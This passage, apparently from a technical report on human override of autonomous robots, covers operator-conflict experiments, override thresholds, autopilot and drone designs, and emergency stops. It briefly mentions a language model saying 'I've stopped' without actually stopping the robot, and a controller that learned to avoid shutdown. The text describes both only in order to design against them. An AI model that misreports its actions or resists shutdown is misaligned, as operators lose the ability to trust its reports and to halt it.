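A correct alert is useless if the operator misses it, as most did in the battery-failure experiment mentioned earlier. *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) describes the experiment in detail. The operators worked at ISAE, the French aeronautics and space institute in Toulouse, and had driven robots before. They sat in a closed room and saw the outdoor test area only through the robot's camera.

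The robot drove itself to the search area. The operator then took the joystick and brought the camera within 1.5 metres of a metal target to read the short message on each side. While she was reading, the experimenter triggered a low-battery event and the robot set off for its base. Three things changed on the screen. The battery icon turned orange with the words "Low battery" below it, the mode display changed to "Supervised" and flashed twice, and the mission panel went from "Search target" to "Back to base".

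The operators knew what these changes meant. Before the mission, the researchers had explained four possible faults and let them practise detecting and handling each one. They had told the operators to let the robot go home immediately if its battery was low.

Any movement of the joystick overrode the robot until the operator released it. Nine of the 13 operators kept steering back to the target, and each time they released the joystick, the robot rolled away again. They had 50 seconds to work out what was happening. Afterwards, all nine said that the robot's behaviour had surprised them but that they had noticed none of the three changes. The eye-tracking data supported their account, since none of them had looked at the battery icon during the conflict. The other four had all looked at the icon and let the robot roll away.

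During the conflict, the nine spent 95% of their viewing time on the video, compared with 82% for the other four. They looked at an average of 3.1 areas of the screen, while the other four looked at 7.8. Their heart rates were about 17 beats a minute above the resting level, compared with three for the other four. Dehais and colleagues conclude that conflict causes stress and narrows attention, so people persist with a task that has stopped making sense. They also suggest that the operators felt committed to the target because it was important to the mission.

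The comparison between the nine and the four is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The four had already looked around the screen more and had lower heart rates before the battery event, so the two groups may have differed from the start. Nobody did the same task without a conflict, and the nine's attention had been narrowing since the start of the mission, so it might have continued to narrow as they approached the target even without one. With only 13 people, the true share of such operators who would miss the alarms could plausibly be anywhere between 39% and 91%.

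Trained people missed three correct indications on a screen in front of them, in a situation they had practised. This finding matters most for design, and it depends less on why they missed them.

### Replacing the video with an explanation

If the operator looks only at the video, adding another icon elsewhere is unlikely to help. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011) briefly removed the video instead, using the same robot, task and battery event. When the failure occurred, the video disappeared for one second, and an explanation of the robot's behaviour replaced it for three seconds. The video then returned with the explanation on top of it for another three seconds. The researchers kept the robot halted throughout.

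The control group of 12 got only the ordinary alarms, and eight of them kept steering without noticing the failure. All 11 people who got the explanation understood what had happened, and ten let the robot go home. The eleventh kept trying to read the target, thinking there was enough power left. Tessier and Dehais report a slightly different result for the second experiment, with nine of 11 giving control back and two believing they had time to continue. With either figure, the difference from the control group is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009 for ten of 11 and p = 0.04 for nine, using Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples).

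However, the 8 of 12 may not independently confirm the 9 of 13, because the two papers may describe largely the same people. Without one 23-year-old who kept steering, the group of 13 would have the same result, average age and average number of screen areas viewed as the control group. Overlap between the papers' participants would not undermine the comparison with the 11 who saw the explanation, but it would mean that the evidence for operators missing the ordinary alarms comes from about 13 people in all.

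The researchers also cannot tell which part of the treatment worked, because they removed the video, explained the conflict and halted the robot all at once. Eye tracking showed that during the blank second before the explanation appeared, nine of the 11 looked away from where the video had been. Five looked first at the battery gauge and three at the mission panel, so the blank screen was enough to get most of them to look in the right place. The experiment did not test whether they would have understood what they saw there without the explanation, or whether the explanation would have worked as well over an uninterrupted video. Halting the robot may also have helped, by ending the struggle for control and giving people time to read.

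People who saw the explanation also spent less of their time on the video afterwards (60%, against 91% in the control group) and had lower heart rates. Dehais and colleagues take this as evidence that the treatment restored their attention. But these differences could partly result from their decisions, since someone who has let the robot go home no longer has a target to read.

In both experiments, operators could override the robot, but the right choice was to leave it in control. The explanation succeeded because operators were convinced by it and did so. Neither experiment tested a case where the operator should take over, such as when the battery gauge is stuck. In such a case, the same explanation might lead the operator to leave a faulty controller in charge.

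Hiding the video from an operator is also dangerous if the robot keeps moving. The ISAE robot stood still during the four seconds when its operators could not see, but a robot moving at 1 m/s would have travelled four metres. Dehais and colleagues regard the technique as a last resort, for serious hazards such as an impending collision and only after ordinary alerts have failed. It also needs a reliable detector. With the 18 false alarms an hour in the earlier example, the robot would stand still unnecessarily for 126 seconds of every hour, and the operator would have no video for 72 of those seconds.

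### What a conflict report should contain

The operator needs to know which command is in effect, why, what will happen next and how to take control. For the inspection robot, the report might read: "Returning to dock. Stick input ignored. Battery gauge reads 14%: 9 minutes of driving left, 6 needed to reach dock. Hold side button to keep driving."

The operator learns from the opening words that the robot has received her command and is not following it, so she can rule out a broken link. With a mode label such as "Supervised", she would have to work this out herself.

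The reason includes numbers because the operators who persisted after the ISAE explanation were guessing how much power remained. Tessier and Dehais give the message as "Battery failure, robot returning to base", which explains the robot's behaviour but does not help anyone judge whether there is time to finish. With three minutes to spare, the inspection robot's operator might reasonably look at the joint first. The reason also names the gauge, because "Battery low" would hide the possibility of a fault. "Battery gauge reads 14%" is true even if the gauge is stuck, and an operator who charged the robot ten minutes ago will know to suspect the gauge.

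The FAA's guidance supports several of these items. Mode displays should show what the autopilot is doing now, what it will do next, and targets such as the selected altitude. If the system that controls engine thrust switches itself on, for example to prevent an unsafe speed, the reason should be obvious to the crew. If a pilot selects a mode and it fails to engage, the failure should be apparent. For a robot, this would mean telling the operator when her attempt to take control has failed, for example, when Spot rejects her commands because her lease is out of date.

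Experiments on transparency, meaning how much a system shows of what it is doing and why, partly support these ideas. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 such experiments published up to January 2021. The benefits were clearest when people accepted or rejected a system's proposals, because more information generally helped them recognise bad proposals without adding to their workload. People who supervised a system and sometimes stepped in, as a robot's operator does, also tended to perform better with more transparency. The results were unclear for people who only watched.

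A few of the experiments bear on particular parts of the report:

| Information added | Who received it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why equipment had failed, as well as what had failed | Nuclear plant operators | Better awareness of the situation |
| An uncrewed aircraft's past, present or planned path | People supervising several aircraft | Better awareness of the situation |
| The expected outcome of a robot's turn ("in order to avoid a collision") | People monitoring and controlling the robot | No difference in awareness |
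| Detailed activity of a plant-wide controller, on separate screens | Nuclear plant operators | Fewer process deviations detected |

When a robot announced that it saw an obstacle and was turning, adding "in order to avoid a collision" made no difference, perhaps because most people could already guess the reason. In an experiment where people supervised a robot in a maze, additional text increased their workload, which the researchers attributed to having to read it. A conflict report should therefore leave out what the operator can already see.

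Van de Merwe and colleagues point out that 12 of the 17 experiments used people with no expertise in the job, and some had as few as ten participants. The tasks also varied widely, from choosing between plans to riding in a self-driving car. The experiments provide only indirect evidence about an operator who is struggling with a robot for control.

### Where and when to show it

The result with the separate screens fits the ISAE experiments, where the information was correct and complete but in the wrong place. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the plant operators could not keep up with both the plant and the controller, and that the extra screens drew their attention away from the plant. A robot should report a conflict where the operator is already looking, which for a remote driver is usually the video.

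Airline experience supports this. Based on aircraft in service, the FAA warns that mode displays alone may be "unclear or not compelling enough" to make crews aware of a change, especially when they are busy, though it gives no figures. Its guidance recommends placing mode displays in the pilot's forward view and using an attention-getting feature, such as a flashing box, for about ten seconds when a prepared mode becomes active. The ISAE display flashed only twice. Where missing a change could be dangerous, the guidance calls for an alert in addition to the display.

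A sound can alert an operator wherever she is looking. The FAA wants both a sound and a visual signal when an autopilot intervenes to keep the aircraft from flying too slowly, but it advises against sounds for routine mode changes. The ISAE researchers deliberately used only visual alarms, so their results do not show whether a beep would have been enough. They cite flight-simulator studies in which pilots absorbed in a conflict also missed audible alarms.

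A robot can also report a conflict before it happens. The FAA describes cases in which an autopilot compensated for a growing problem, such as ice building up on one side, until it reached the limit of its authority and disengaged, suddenly leaving the crew with an aircraft that was hard to control. The FAA's guidance recommends alerting the crew while they still have time to take over calmly, a principle it calls "bark before bite". The ISAE robot set off for home at the same moment its alarms appeared. If the inspection robot announced at 25% charge that it would turn back at 20%, its operator could look at the pipe joint or change the plan before it turned.

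## How an operator's input takes control from the robot

Suppose the operator has read the conflict report and still wants to see the pipe joint, so she pushes the stick. A sensor measures the push, and software compares the reading with an override threshold, which is the force, deflection or duration an input must reach to take control. If the input reaches the threshold, the autonomous controller either stops driving the wheels while she steers or switches off altogether. The robot then has to report which has happened and change from the controller's commands to hers without a jolt.

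### Setting the threshold

The threshold has to separate deliberate input from accidental movement of the stick, such as from a sleeve or a resting thumb. Suppose a resting thumb deflects the stick by up to 8% of its travel, while the operator's gentlest deliberate corrections are about 12%. With a threshold of 5%, the resting thumb could trigger an override by accident, and with a threshold of 20%, the gentlest corrections wouldn't register. A threshold of 10% would avoid both problems, but if a worn spring left the stick 5% off centre, the resting thumb could register as 13% and trigger an override.

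Requiring the input to last for a set time protects against accidental knocks but delays the response to a real command.

Whether an accidental takeover or an ignored command is worse depends on the situation. An accidental takeover wastes a few seconds if the robot is in an empty corridor, but it could crash a drone whose pilot is looking elsewhere. Ignoring a command is most dangerous when the operator has seen something that the robot has not. People who get no response tend to push harder, which partly makes up for a force threshold that is too high, provided that no harm builds up before they push hard enough.

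Passing the threshold can cause a jolt. Suppose the robot is driving to its dock at 1 m/s when the operator takes over with a small stick deflection that commands 0.3 m/s. If the software sends this command straight to the motors, the robot brakes hard and might tip if it is tall. If the software limits deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the robot slows smoothly but takes 1.4 s and travels 0.91 m before reaching the new speed. An operator who pulls the stick back to avoid a collision needs much harder braking, so a single limit will not suit both cases.

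### The specification for autopilots

The FAA's guidance on airliner autopilots, advisory circular AC 25.1329-1C, covers these steps in more detail than most documents. It describes one acceptable way to meet the certification rule.

An autopilot designed to disengage when a pilot overrides it should do so at a "significant" force, one consistent with an intention to overpower it. It should stay engaged if a pilot gently bumps the control column while getting into the seat. On some aircraft types, the FAA has found 25 pounds (about 111 N) to be a significant force in phases of flight other than the approach. It has also accepted higher forces for some approaches, landings and go-arounds (abandoned landings followed by a climb) because they reduce nuisance disengagements.

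In normal conditions, the disengagement may cause no more than a "minor transient". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight guidance system* section defines a transient as a disturbance that neither the crew's inputs nor the surrounding conditions account for. It is minor if it leaves safety margins largely intact and handling it is well within the crew's abilities. A warning should then sound until a pilot silences it, for example by pressing the disengagement button. Each control wheel has one, which the pilot should be able to reach without shifting her grip. Pressing it shows her intention without her having to meet a force threshold.

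The FAA says that the force needed to disengage an autopilot may differ from the force needed to move the aircraft's control surfaces against it. A pilot can therefore be steering while the autopilot is still engaged and working against her. The guidance says that a sustained push below the disengagement threshold must not create a potential hazard, for example through automatic trim. Trim adjusts the aircraft so that the pilot does not have to keep pushing or pulling to hold its attitude. If the autopilot trims the nose up while the pilot pushes it down, the two effects can cancel for a while. When the autopilot disengages, the pilot suddenly has to deal with the remaining trim.

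Some autopilots stay engaged no matter how hard the pilot pushes on the controls. For these, the guidance requires the aircraft to remain safe even if the pilot suddenly lets go. The guidance also covers small, slow pushes by pilots who want to "assist" the autopilot rather than oppose it.

### China Airlines flight 140

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600R flying from Taipei crashed at Nagoya, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) shows how trim can counteract a pilot who keeps pushing the control column forward.

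The first officer was flying the approach by hand, at about 1,070 feet, when he accidentally triggered the go lever, which selects go-around mode. The lever is below the knob of the thrust lever and moves in the same direction as fingers closing around the knob. Thrust increased and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain told the first officer to disengage the mode, and the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend back to the path. Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, perhaps hoping they would recapture the path. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots commanded a climb.

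Pushing hard enough on the wheel mechanically disconnected the autopilot from the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. Releasing the wheel reconnected it. But the autopilot kept control of the stabiliser, the much larger tail surface to which the elevators are attached. While the first officer held the elevators nose-down, the autopilot moved the stabiliser from −5.3° to −12.3°, close to its nose-up limit, in about 18 seconds. At first his push cancelled the stabiliser's effect, and when he reduced thrust the aircraft began to descend. Then the nose started to rise, although he was still pushing.

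The cockpit recording suggests he tried the trim switch three times. It had no effect, because the aircraft disables the switch while an autopilot is engaged. After about 30 seconds he disengaged the autopilots, which left the stabiliser where it was. "Sir, I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. A protection against stalling then increased thrust automatically, which pushed the nose up further. The captain took over, held the wheel fully forward and soon abandoned the landing. The nose rose to more than 52° and the aircraft stalled. It hit the ground 56 seconds after the autopilots disengaged.

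The crew heard the disengagement warning, but there was no alarm for the stabiliser. Its position indicator and the turning trim wheels were on the centre pedestal, outside the pilots' normal view, in a dark cockpit. During the aircraft's development, a sound had accompanied stabiliser movement in automatic flight too. The British regulator asked Airbus to reduce the excessive use of this sound during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it whenever an autopilot was in command.

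In most modes, a push of more than 15 kilograms-force (147 N, or 33 pounds) would have disengaged the aircraft's autopilot, but this threshold did not apply in go-around mode. After similar incidents at Helsinki in 1989 and Moscow in 1991, Airbus issued a bulletin in June 1993 that extended the threshold to go-around mode above 400 feet. Airbus classed the change as "Recommended", and China Airlines decided to make it when a flight control computer next needed repair, but none needed repair before the accident.

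The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission believes that the change would have disengaged the autopilots and kept the aircraft out of this condition, but notes that the stabiliser could still run against the pilot below 400 feet on a modified aircraft. Higher up, a steady push just under 15 kilograms-force would presumably also have let the stabiliser run against the pilot. Because a threshold alone cannot solve the problem, the FAA's separate rule about sustained pushes matters. The Commission recommended reviewing the disconnect function so that it would work at any altitude, and providing a way to prevent trim from building up against a pilot.

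Besides the override design, the commission's list of 12 causes includes the captain's delay in taking over and poor coordination between the pilots. The pilots may also have confused two kinds of override, since the A300 had another function that let them help the autopilot capture the descent path. The operating manual described override as protection against an autopilot behaving abnormally and prohibited it when the autopilot was working normally, but gave no criterion for telling when to use it.

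Robots can have a similar problem with integral control, a common technique in which a motor controller pushes harder the longer an error lasts. Suppose an operator holds a robot arm 5 cm off its path for four seconds, pushing too gently to pass a 50 N threshold. A controller that adds 2 N per second for every centimetre of error will have built up 40 N by then, and the arm will lurch when she lets go. The designer can prevent this by freezing the build-up while someone is pushing. If she passes the threshold and the controller switches off at once, the force she was pushing against disappears, and her push can throw the arm further off its path. Fading out the controller's force over a fraction of a second would soften this jolt.

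### Drones

A drone's control stick usually measures how far the pilot moves it, not how hard she pushes. According to older documentation for the open-source autopilot PX4, a pilot using earlier versions took over by moving the stick past a set deflection. Version 1.18 instead checks how fast the stick moves. According to PX4's release notes, this prevents accidental takeovers when the pilot holds or trims the stick slightly off centre.

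The default threshold is one unit of stick travel per second. PX4's *Hold Mode (Multicopter)* page gives the example of moving the stick half its travel in about half a second, which is enough to take control. A stick held still never triggers an override, however far it is from the centre. This solves the worn-spring problem, but a cautious pilot who eases the stick from the centre to its limit over two seconds moves it at only half the threshold speed, so the drone continues its mission. A fast knock could still trigger an override. Lowering the threshold would let the cautious pilot take control, but more knocks would also trigger overrides.

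Once the stick passes the threshold, the drone switches to Position mode, in which the pilot steers and the drone hovers when she centres the sticks. If the drone has no position estimate, it switches to Altitude mode instead. The mission does not resume when she releases the stick, so she has to select it again. Her ground station shows the mode change, but she could easily miss it while watching the drone. She cannot take over this way in some failsafe states, when the drone is responding to a serious fault.

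The change affects which controllers a pilot can override. Under the older settings, stick override was on by default in PX4's own automatic modes and had a separate setting for offboard mode, in which an external computer commands the drone. The new threshold applies to both kinds of mode. This matters for research robots, which often run their autonomous controllers on an external computer.

Owners can also change the override behaviour by accident. According to PX4, loading a settings file from version 1.17 does not apply the old override setting. If someone had turned stick override off and then loaded that file onto a new drone, stick override would be on, because the new setting would keep its default.

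The rule applies only to multicopters and to aircraft hovering like one. For fixed-wing drones, older PX4 documentation says the software ignores stick movement in autonomous flight, so the pilot has to change mode. PX4's *Manual Mode (Fixed-Wing)* page describes one mode that bypasses the main flight controller and sends the pilot's commands through a separate safety processor. This mode still works if the main controller's software malfunctions, whereas a stick-speed check inside that software might not. But the aircraft no longer stabilises itself, so the pilot needs to be able to fly it unaided.

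ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, has a Guided mode for commands from a computer. In the forum thread *Stick mixing while in Guided Mode*, a pilot flying indoors asked whether moving the sticks could override the computer before the drone hit a wall. A reply recommended switching to an altitude-hold mode, or setting up a script to make the switch when the sticks left their dead zones. The pilot objected that the drone might drift in that mode. Drift could make the drone harder to keep off the wall even after the pilot takes control.

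Software can also act on an old input as if it were new. Some pilots connect both a joystick and an ordinary radio transmitter. The forum post *If using joystick and regular RC, don't override the flight mode channel* explains that when the joystick link failed, ArduPilot fell back on the transmitter without checking that the transmitter's values were recent. If the transmitter was out of range too, the drone briefly acted on the last values it had received. An old position of the mode switch could then change the flight mode although nobody had touched the switch. The timeouts in twist_mux, described earlier, are meant to prevent this kind of error.

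### Cars

Drivers keep their hands on or near the controls, so car makers can use the steering wheel and pedals for override. UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, limits the force needed to override lane-keeping assistance to 50 N, so that no driver has to struggle with the wheel. This is less than half the 25 pounds of force in the FAA's example, which is also meant to be high enough that an accidental bump doesn't trigger an override.

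Even within one car, the system's response when the driver releases a control varies. Pressing the brake normally cancels cruise control until the driver turns it back on, while pressing the accelerator suspends it only until she lifts her foot. Lane-keeping assistance generally resumes steering when she relaxes her grip. UN Regulation 171, which covers assistance systems that the driver must supervise, allows the system to stay active during an override as long as the driver has priority.

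An accidental takeover is more dangerous when the driver may be looking elsewhere. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself under limited conditions. It requires a steering override threshold based on both force and duration, which must vary with signs of the driver's attentiveness. The same nudge can therefore count as a command from a driver watching the road but not from one reaching for a bag. Braking harder than the system also overrides it. When the system switches off, it must give the driver at least a visible signal. However, the regulation lets the system reduce or suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision.

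The attention check makes the threshold depend on a second detector, which can also be wrong. If the camera wrongly classifies a driver in sunglasses as inattentive, she may have to turn the wheel harder when she urgently needs to steer.

### Robot arms and surgical consoles

People who work within reach of an industrial arm often carry an enabling device, a switch that permits motion only while they hold it in its middle position. Letting go stops the arm, and so does squeezing harder, because a startled person may do either. No one has to choose a force threshold to distinguish commands from accidents, because moving the switch out of the middle position is enough to stop the arm. After release, the arm stays stopped until someone holds the switch again or deliberately restarts automatic operation.

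In hand guiding, the operator moves the arm by pushing it, normally while holding an enabling device. A sensor measures her push, and the software moves the arm in that direction. The force threshold has to allow for the tool's weight. If someone attaches a 2 kg tool without entering its weight in the software, the sensor registers a downward push of about 20 N. With a 15 N threshold, the arm will sink as soon as the operator enables it, because the tool's weight acts as a steady, unintended input, like an off-centre stick.

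The operator can feel that guiding is working because the arm moves with her hand. She cannot tell from this whether the robot will resume its earlier task afterwards, so the display or a light on the arm should show it.

Most surgical robots have little autonomous motion to override, because the surgeon commands the instruments directly, but their consoles are useful examples of how to connect and disconnect an operator's controls safely. On Intuitive's da Vinci, a sensor detects the surgeon's head at the viewer, and the instruments hold still if she moves her head away. A clutch pedal disconnects the hand controls so she can move her hands to a more comfortable position. When she releases the pedal, the instruments follow her movements from their current position. If they moved to match the new position of her hands instead, they could jump inside the patient.

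### Spoken commands

Some robots now use a language model to turn spoken instructions into actions. Speech is convenient for changing a goal ("inspect the joint before you dock") but a poor way to take control quickly.

Several steps have to succeed before a spoken "stop" stops the robot. The microphone has to pick up the word over the noise of the motors, and the software has to detect that the speaker has finished, transcribe the word and pass the text to the model. The model then has to interpret the text as a command and call the function that stops the robot. If saying the word takes 0.4 s, waiting for silence 0.6 s, transcription 0.3 s and the model's response 1.0 s, the robot receives the command 2.3 s after the operator starts speaking. At 1 m/s, it travels 2.3 m in that time. A joystick command might arrive in 0.1 s.

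The robot can also misinterpret a command. "Stop at the pipe joint" sets a destination, and "don't stop" tells the robot to keep moving. A model might also reply "I've stopped" without calling the function that stops the wheels, since the reply and the function call are separate outputs. A spoken confirmation should therefore depend on the measured wheel speed.

Even a correct stop command may not stop the robot immediately or keep it stopped. If the controller sends the motors a second of planned movement at a time, the robot may finish that movement after the model has cancelled the task. And if "stop" cancels only the current action, the inspection robot's planner may detect that the battery is still low and send it to the dock again. The software has to discard queued movements and block new ones until the operator allows them.

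A small program that listens only for the word "stop" can avoid much of the delay by halting the robot without waiting for the language model. But it has the same threshold problem as a joystick. If it reacts to anything resembling the word, a colleague saying "the last stop on the route" will halt the robot, but if it requires a clear match, it may miss a shout from someone who has a strong accent or is wearing a mask.

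A robot that misses a spoken command also cannot tell that the operator said anything. By contrast, if her grip on an enabling device fails, the robot detects the lost signal and stops. An operator who relies on speech therefore needs physical controls within reach, including an emergency stop that does not depend on the language model.

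## Stopping the robot and keeping it safe once stopped

An emergency stop lets the operator stop the motors without going through the autonomous controller. On a simple wheeled robot, current flows through the closed contacts of the stop button while the robot is allowed to move. Pressing the button breaks the circuit, and a relay disconnects the motors. The navigation software may keep commanding 1 m/s, but the motors have no power. A cut wire or a loose plug also breaks the circuit, so these faults stop the robot instead of disabling the button.

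Unlike a joystick override, a separate stop circuit does not rely on the controller's software to yield control. It would therefore also stop a robot whose controller had learned to avoid shutdown, provided that the controller could not influence the circuit.

More complicated robots have a small dedicated computer in the path. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes one on Digit, the company's two-legged warehouse robot, that intervenes if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. NVIDIA sells a robot computer whose safety processor is physically isolated from the part that runs the AI software and has its own power, clocks, inputs and outputs.

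### What a stop has to do

ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (ISO, 2015), is the international standard for emergency stops. It requires the stop to work at all times and override every other function in every mode, without impairing other protection such as a means of freeing a trapped person. A single human action must trigger it. The person deciding whether to press the button should not have to think about what the stop will do. This requirement causes problems with robots that can fall.

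A second standard, IEC 60204-1, defines three categories of stop, which Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises for users of its robot arms:

| Category | How the machine stops | Motor power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Without control, as power disappears | Off immediately |
| 1 | Under control | On until the machine has stopped, then off |
| 2 | Under control | Stays on |

According to *Stop Category*, in the sensor maker wenglor's glossary, stop categories 0 and 1 are acceptable in an emergency but category 2 is not. Category 2 leaves the motors powered, so a faulty command could move the machine again.

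A category 0 stop depends on the fewest parts, but it may not stop the machine soonest. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's zone while it coasts down without power. A category 1 stop can use the motors as brakes, as long as the drives and their software still work. The ABB manual in ManualsLib's *1.1.3 Protective stop and emergency stop* describes an arm controller that brakes with the motors and removes their power after about one second. If the braking failed on a mobile robot with the same delay moving at 1.5 m/s, it would travel about 1.5 m before losing power, and then coast.

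### How far the robot travels

Suppose a colleague steps into the corridor while the inspection robot is driving at 1.5 m/s. The operator takes 1.0 s to react and press the button, the radio link and controller take another 0.2 s, and the robot then brakes at 2 m/s². The stopping distance is

d = v · t + v² / (2a) = 1.5 × 1.2 + 1.5² / (2 × 2) = 1.8 + 0.56 ≈ 2.4 m,

where v is the speed, t the total delay and a the deceleration.

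The robot covers about three-quarters of this distance before it starts to brake. Brakes twice as strong would shorten it by only 0.28 m, whereas halving the speed would cut it to about 1.0 m. A one-second delay in the operator's video would add 1.5 m, because she would be reacting to an old picture.

A colleague two metres ahead of the robot therefore can't rely on the operator's stop button. ISO allows the emergency stop to supplement other safeguards but not to replace them. The robot needs its own way to detect people, or a barrier that keeps them out.

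Manufacturers' figures need similar care. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Arm Safety and Operations Manual* (2025) gives a maximum response time of 200 ms and tells operators to assume the robot needs at least 1.2 m to the front and rear and 2 m to the sides to complete a stop. These clearances allow for the arm, which may swing out to its full length in any direction as it loses power. Rainbow Robotics' *emergency stop procedures* for its four-legged RBQ robot advise allowing up to about 1 m on flat ground and more on slopes. Neither manual mentions a person's reaction time alongside these figures, so it is safer to add it.

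### Stopping by radio

A remote operator's stop button usually has to work by radio, and a robot that stopped only when it received a "stop" message would keep driving if the link failed. The usual solution is a heartbeat like Spot's, described earlier, in which the console sends regular messages and the robot stops when they cease.

Boston Dynamics' Spot robot also checks that the program sending it messages is still working. With each reply, Spot sends a number that the program must return with every binary digit inverted. A crashed program that kept repeating its last message would return the wrong number, which does not reset Spot's timer. When the timer runs out, Spot turns off its motors.

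A longer timeout increases the stopping distance. If the operator presses the button just after the link fails, a robot with a 0.5 s timeout can travel another 0.75 m at 1.5 m/s before it reacts. Spot allows a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds, or more than 18 hours, for the program whose messages its firmware checks. A customer could therefore set a timeout within the limit that gives no useful protection against a lost link.

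Very short timeouts cause false stops. Suppose the console sends ten messages a second and the link loses 5% of them at random. A robot that stops after three missed messages in a row would stop falsely about 34 times in an eight-hour shift. If it waited for five, it would stop falsely about once in 12 shifts, but it would react 0.2 s later and travel another 0.3 m. Real losses cluster, so waiting for two more messages would help less than this example suggests.

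A false stop on a wheeled robot mostly wastes time, because someone has to go and restart the robot. The stopped robot can also block an exit, and people who deal with several false stops a day may lengthen the timeout or stop using the system. If the robot has to balance, a false stop can itself be dangerous. Agility Robotics reports that it once connected its Digit robot to an external safety controller, and that Digit fell when communication between them had problems. The company then moved the controller on board and gave Digit a controlled stop for when the link fails.

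Radio can also stop a whole fleet. Modern Materials Handling's *Wireless e-stop technology improves safety around warehouse robots* describes a caged warehouse area with a transmitter on its door. Opening the door stops every robot inside, so nobody has to approach a moving robot to press its stop button. The article gives the supplier's contact details and reads like publicity. According to the article, the stop command will "always be sent and received successfully", which no radio can guarantee. However, the transmitter keeps in constant contact with each robot, so the system does not need that guarantee if the robots stop when contact is lost. When the article was written, the system had been tested only in small runs.

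### When cutting the power causes harm

ISO requires the machine to stop without creating additional hazards, and notes that some equipment may therefore have to keep running, such as brakes and magnetic chucks (devices that hold metal parts by magnetism). An arm that carries a steel plate with an electromagnet will drop the plate if the stop cuts power to the magnet as well as the joints. A designer can power the magnet separately, or use a gripper held closed by a spring.

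A drone that loses motor power at a height of 30 m hits the ground about 2.5 s later at roughly 24 m/s, ignoring air resistance. Drone autopilots therefore commonly respond to a lost link by hovering, landing or flying home. Cutting the motors makes sense when continued flight would be worse than a crash, or when the drone is on the ground with someone's hand near a propeller.

A surgical robot can cause harm even by retreating to a standard position, because an instrument may be holding tissue inside the patient. The instrument generally has to stay still, and staff need a way to open its jaws and withdraw it by hand if the power does not return.

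Makers of legged robots differ on how stiff the joints should be during a fall. Spot's emergency stop is a category 0 stop, and it makes the arm go limp. Boston Dynamics explains that a stiff arm might flail, or the robot might fall on locked joints and take longer to come to rest. RBQ's joints switch to high damping, in which they resist movement but accept no commands, and the robot sinks to the floor under its own weight.

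On flat ground, Spot lowers its body as it loses power, but on a slope or stairs it may tip over. If it misbehaves on a staircase with someone below, the operator would have to consider whether stopping it might make things worse. This is hard to reconcile with ISO's demand that operators should not have to consider the effects of a stop. Boston Dynamics recommends that programmers use a stop that makes Spot sit down before it loses power, but this requires the legs and their software to work.

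### Safe states for humanoids

Balance is harder on two legs than on four. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* that a humanoid cannot simply cut its power in an emergency and must instead run a fallback program that brings it to a stable position. Digit has a category 1 stop for this purpose, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*.

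This gives up some of the independence that makes an emergency stop trustworthy. If the balance software has failed, a stop that relies on the same software may fail too, and the robot will fall whether or not the power goes off. Agility keeps its deployed Digits behind physical barriers and hopes its next model will be able to work near people without barriers.

Whether a humanoid can stop also depends on what it is doing at the time. Sun and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens, define the value of a state x as

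V(x) = Pr(the robot reaches the safe pose in time, without a failure on the way | the stop begins in x).

Failures include falls, forbidden collisions and joints pushed past their limits. In the safe pose, the robot stands still with both feet firmly on the ground and both arms raised alongside the body. A state x counts as stoppable if V(x), the probability that a stop from that state succeeds, is at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, a stride from which 93 stops in 100 succeed would not qualify. Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate V from simulated stops. The robot can run the network continuously and stop by itself before it enters a state from which a stop would probably fail, although any underestimate of V may cause a needless stop.

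Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a program to stop the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid. In simulation, it stopped the robot upright from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states taken from recordings of human movement. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and dropped between 2 and 3 m/s.

For the remaining cases, they added a check that runs before the robot commits to stopping. One network estimates the probability that the stop will succeed, and another produces a danger score that it learned from the robot's height, tilt and speed. The robot tries to stay upright only if both estimates were favourable in all of the last five readings, which span about a tenth of a second. Otherwise it damps its joints and falls.

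In 16,161 simulated stops, 797 attempts to stay upright failed. The check would have approved only 31 of those, but it would also have rejected 1,491 attempts that succeeded. With the check, the robot would end up on the floor 2,288 times, counting the 31 failed attempts and every attempt the check rejected, compared with 797 times if it always tried to stay upright. The check is therefore worthwhile only if a damped fall does much less harm than a failed attempt to stay upright. Long and colleagues call their falling behaviour intentionally simple and suggest that others could replace it with a better one.

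They also tried five motions on a real G1, with 30 attempts at each. Stops failed in 28 attempts on the hardest motion and in one to three on each of the three easiest. Nobody logged the robot's pose, so Long and colleagues inferred the failures from the networks' own readings, which makes this a weak test of whether the networks were right. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't check whether waiting would make a stop possible. A running robot with both feet off the ground, for example, might be unable to stop then but able to a few tenths of a second later.

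Both research groups aim to leave the robot standing, whereas Spot and RBQ end up on the ground. This avoids a fall, but a humanoid normally needs motor power to stay standing. If the power stays on, the stop is in effect category 2, which cannot be used for emergencies according to wenglor's glossary. If the power is to be cut, the robot must first reach a position it can hold without power, such as sitting or kneeling.

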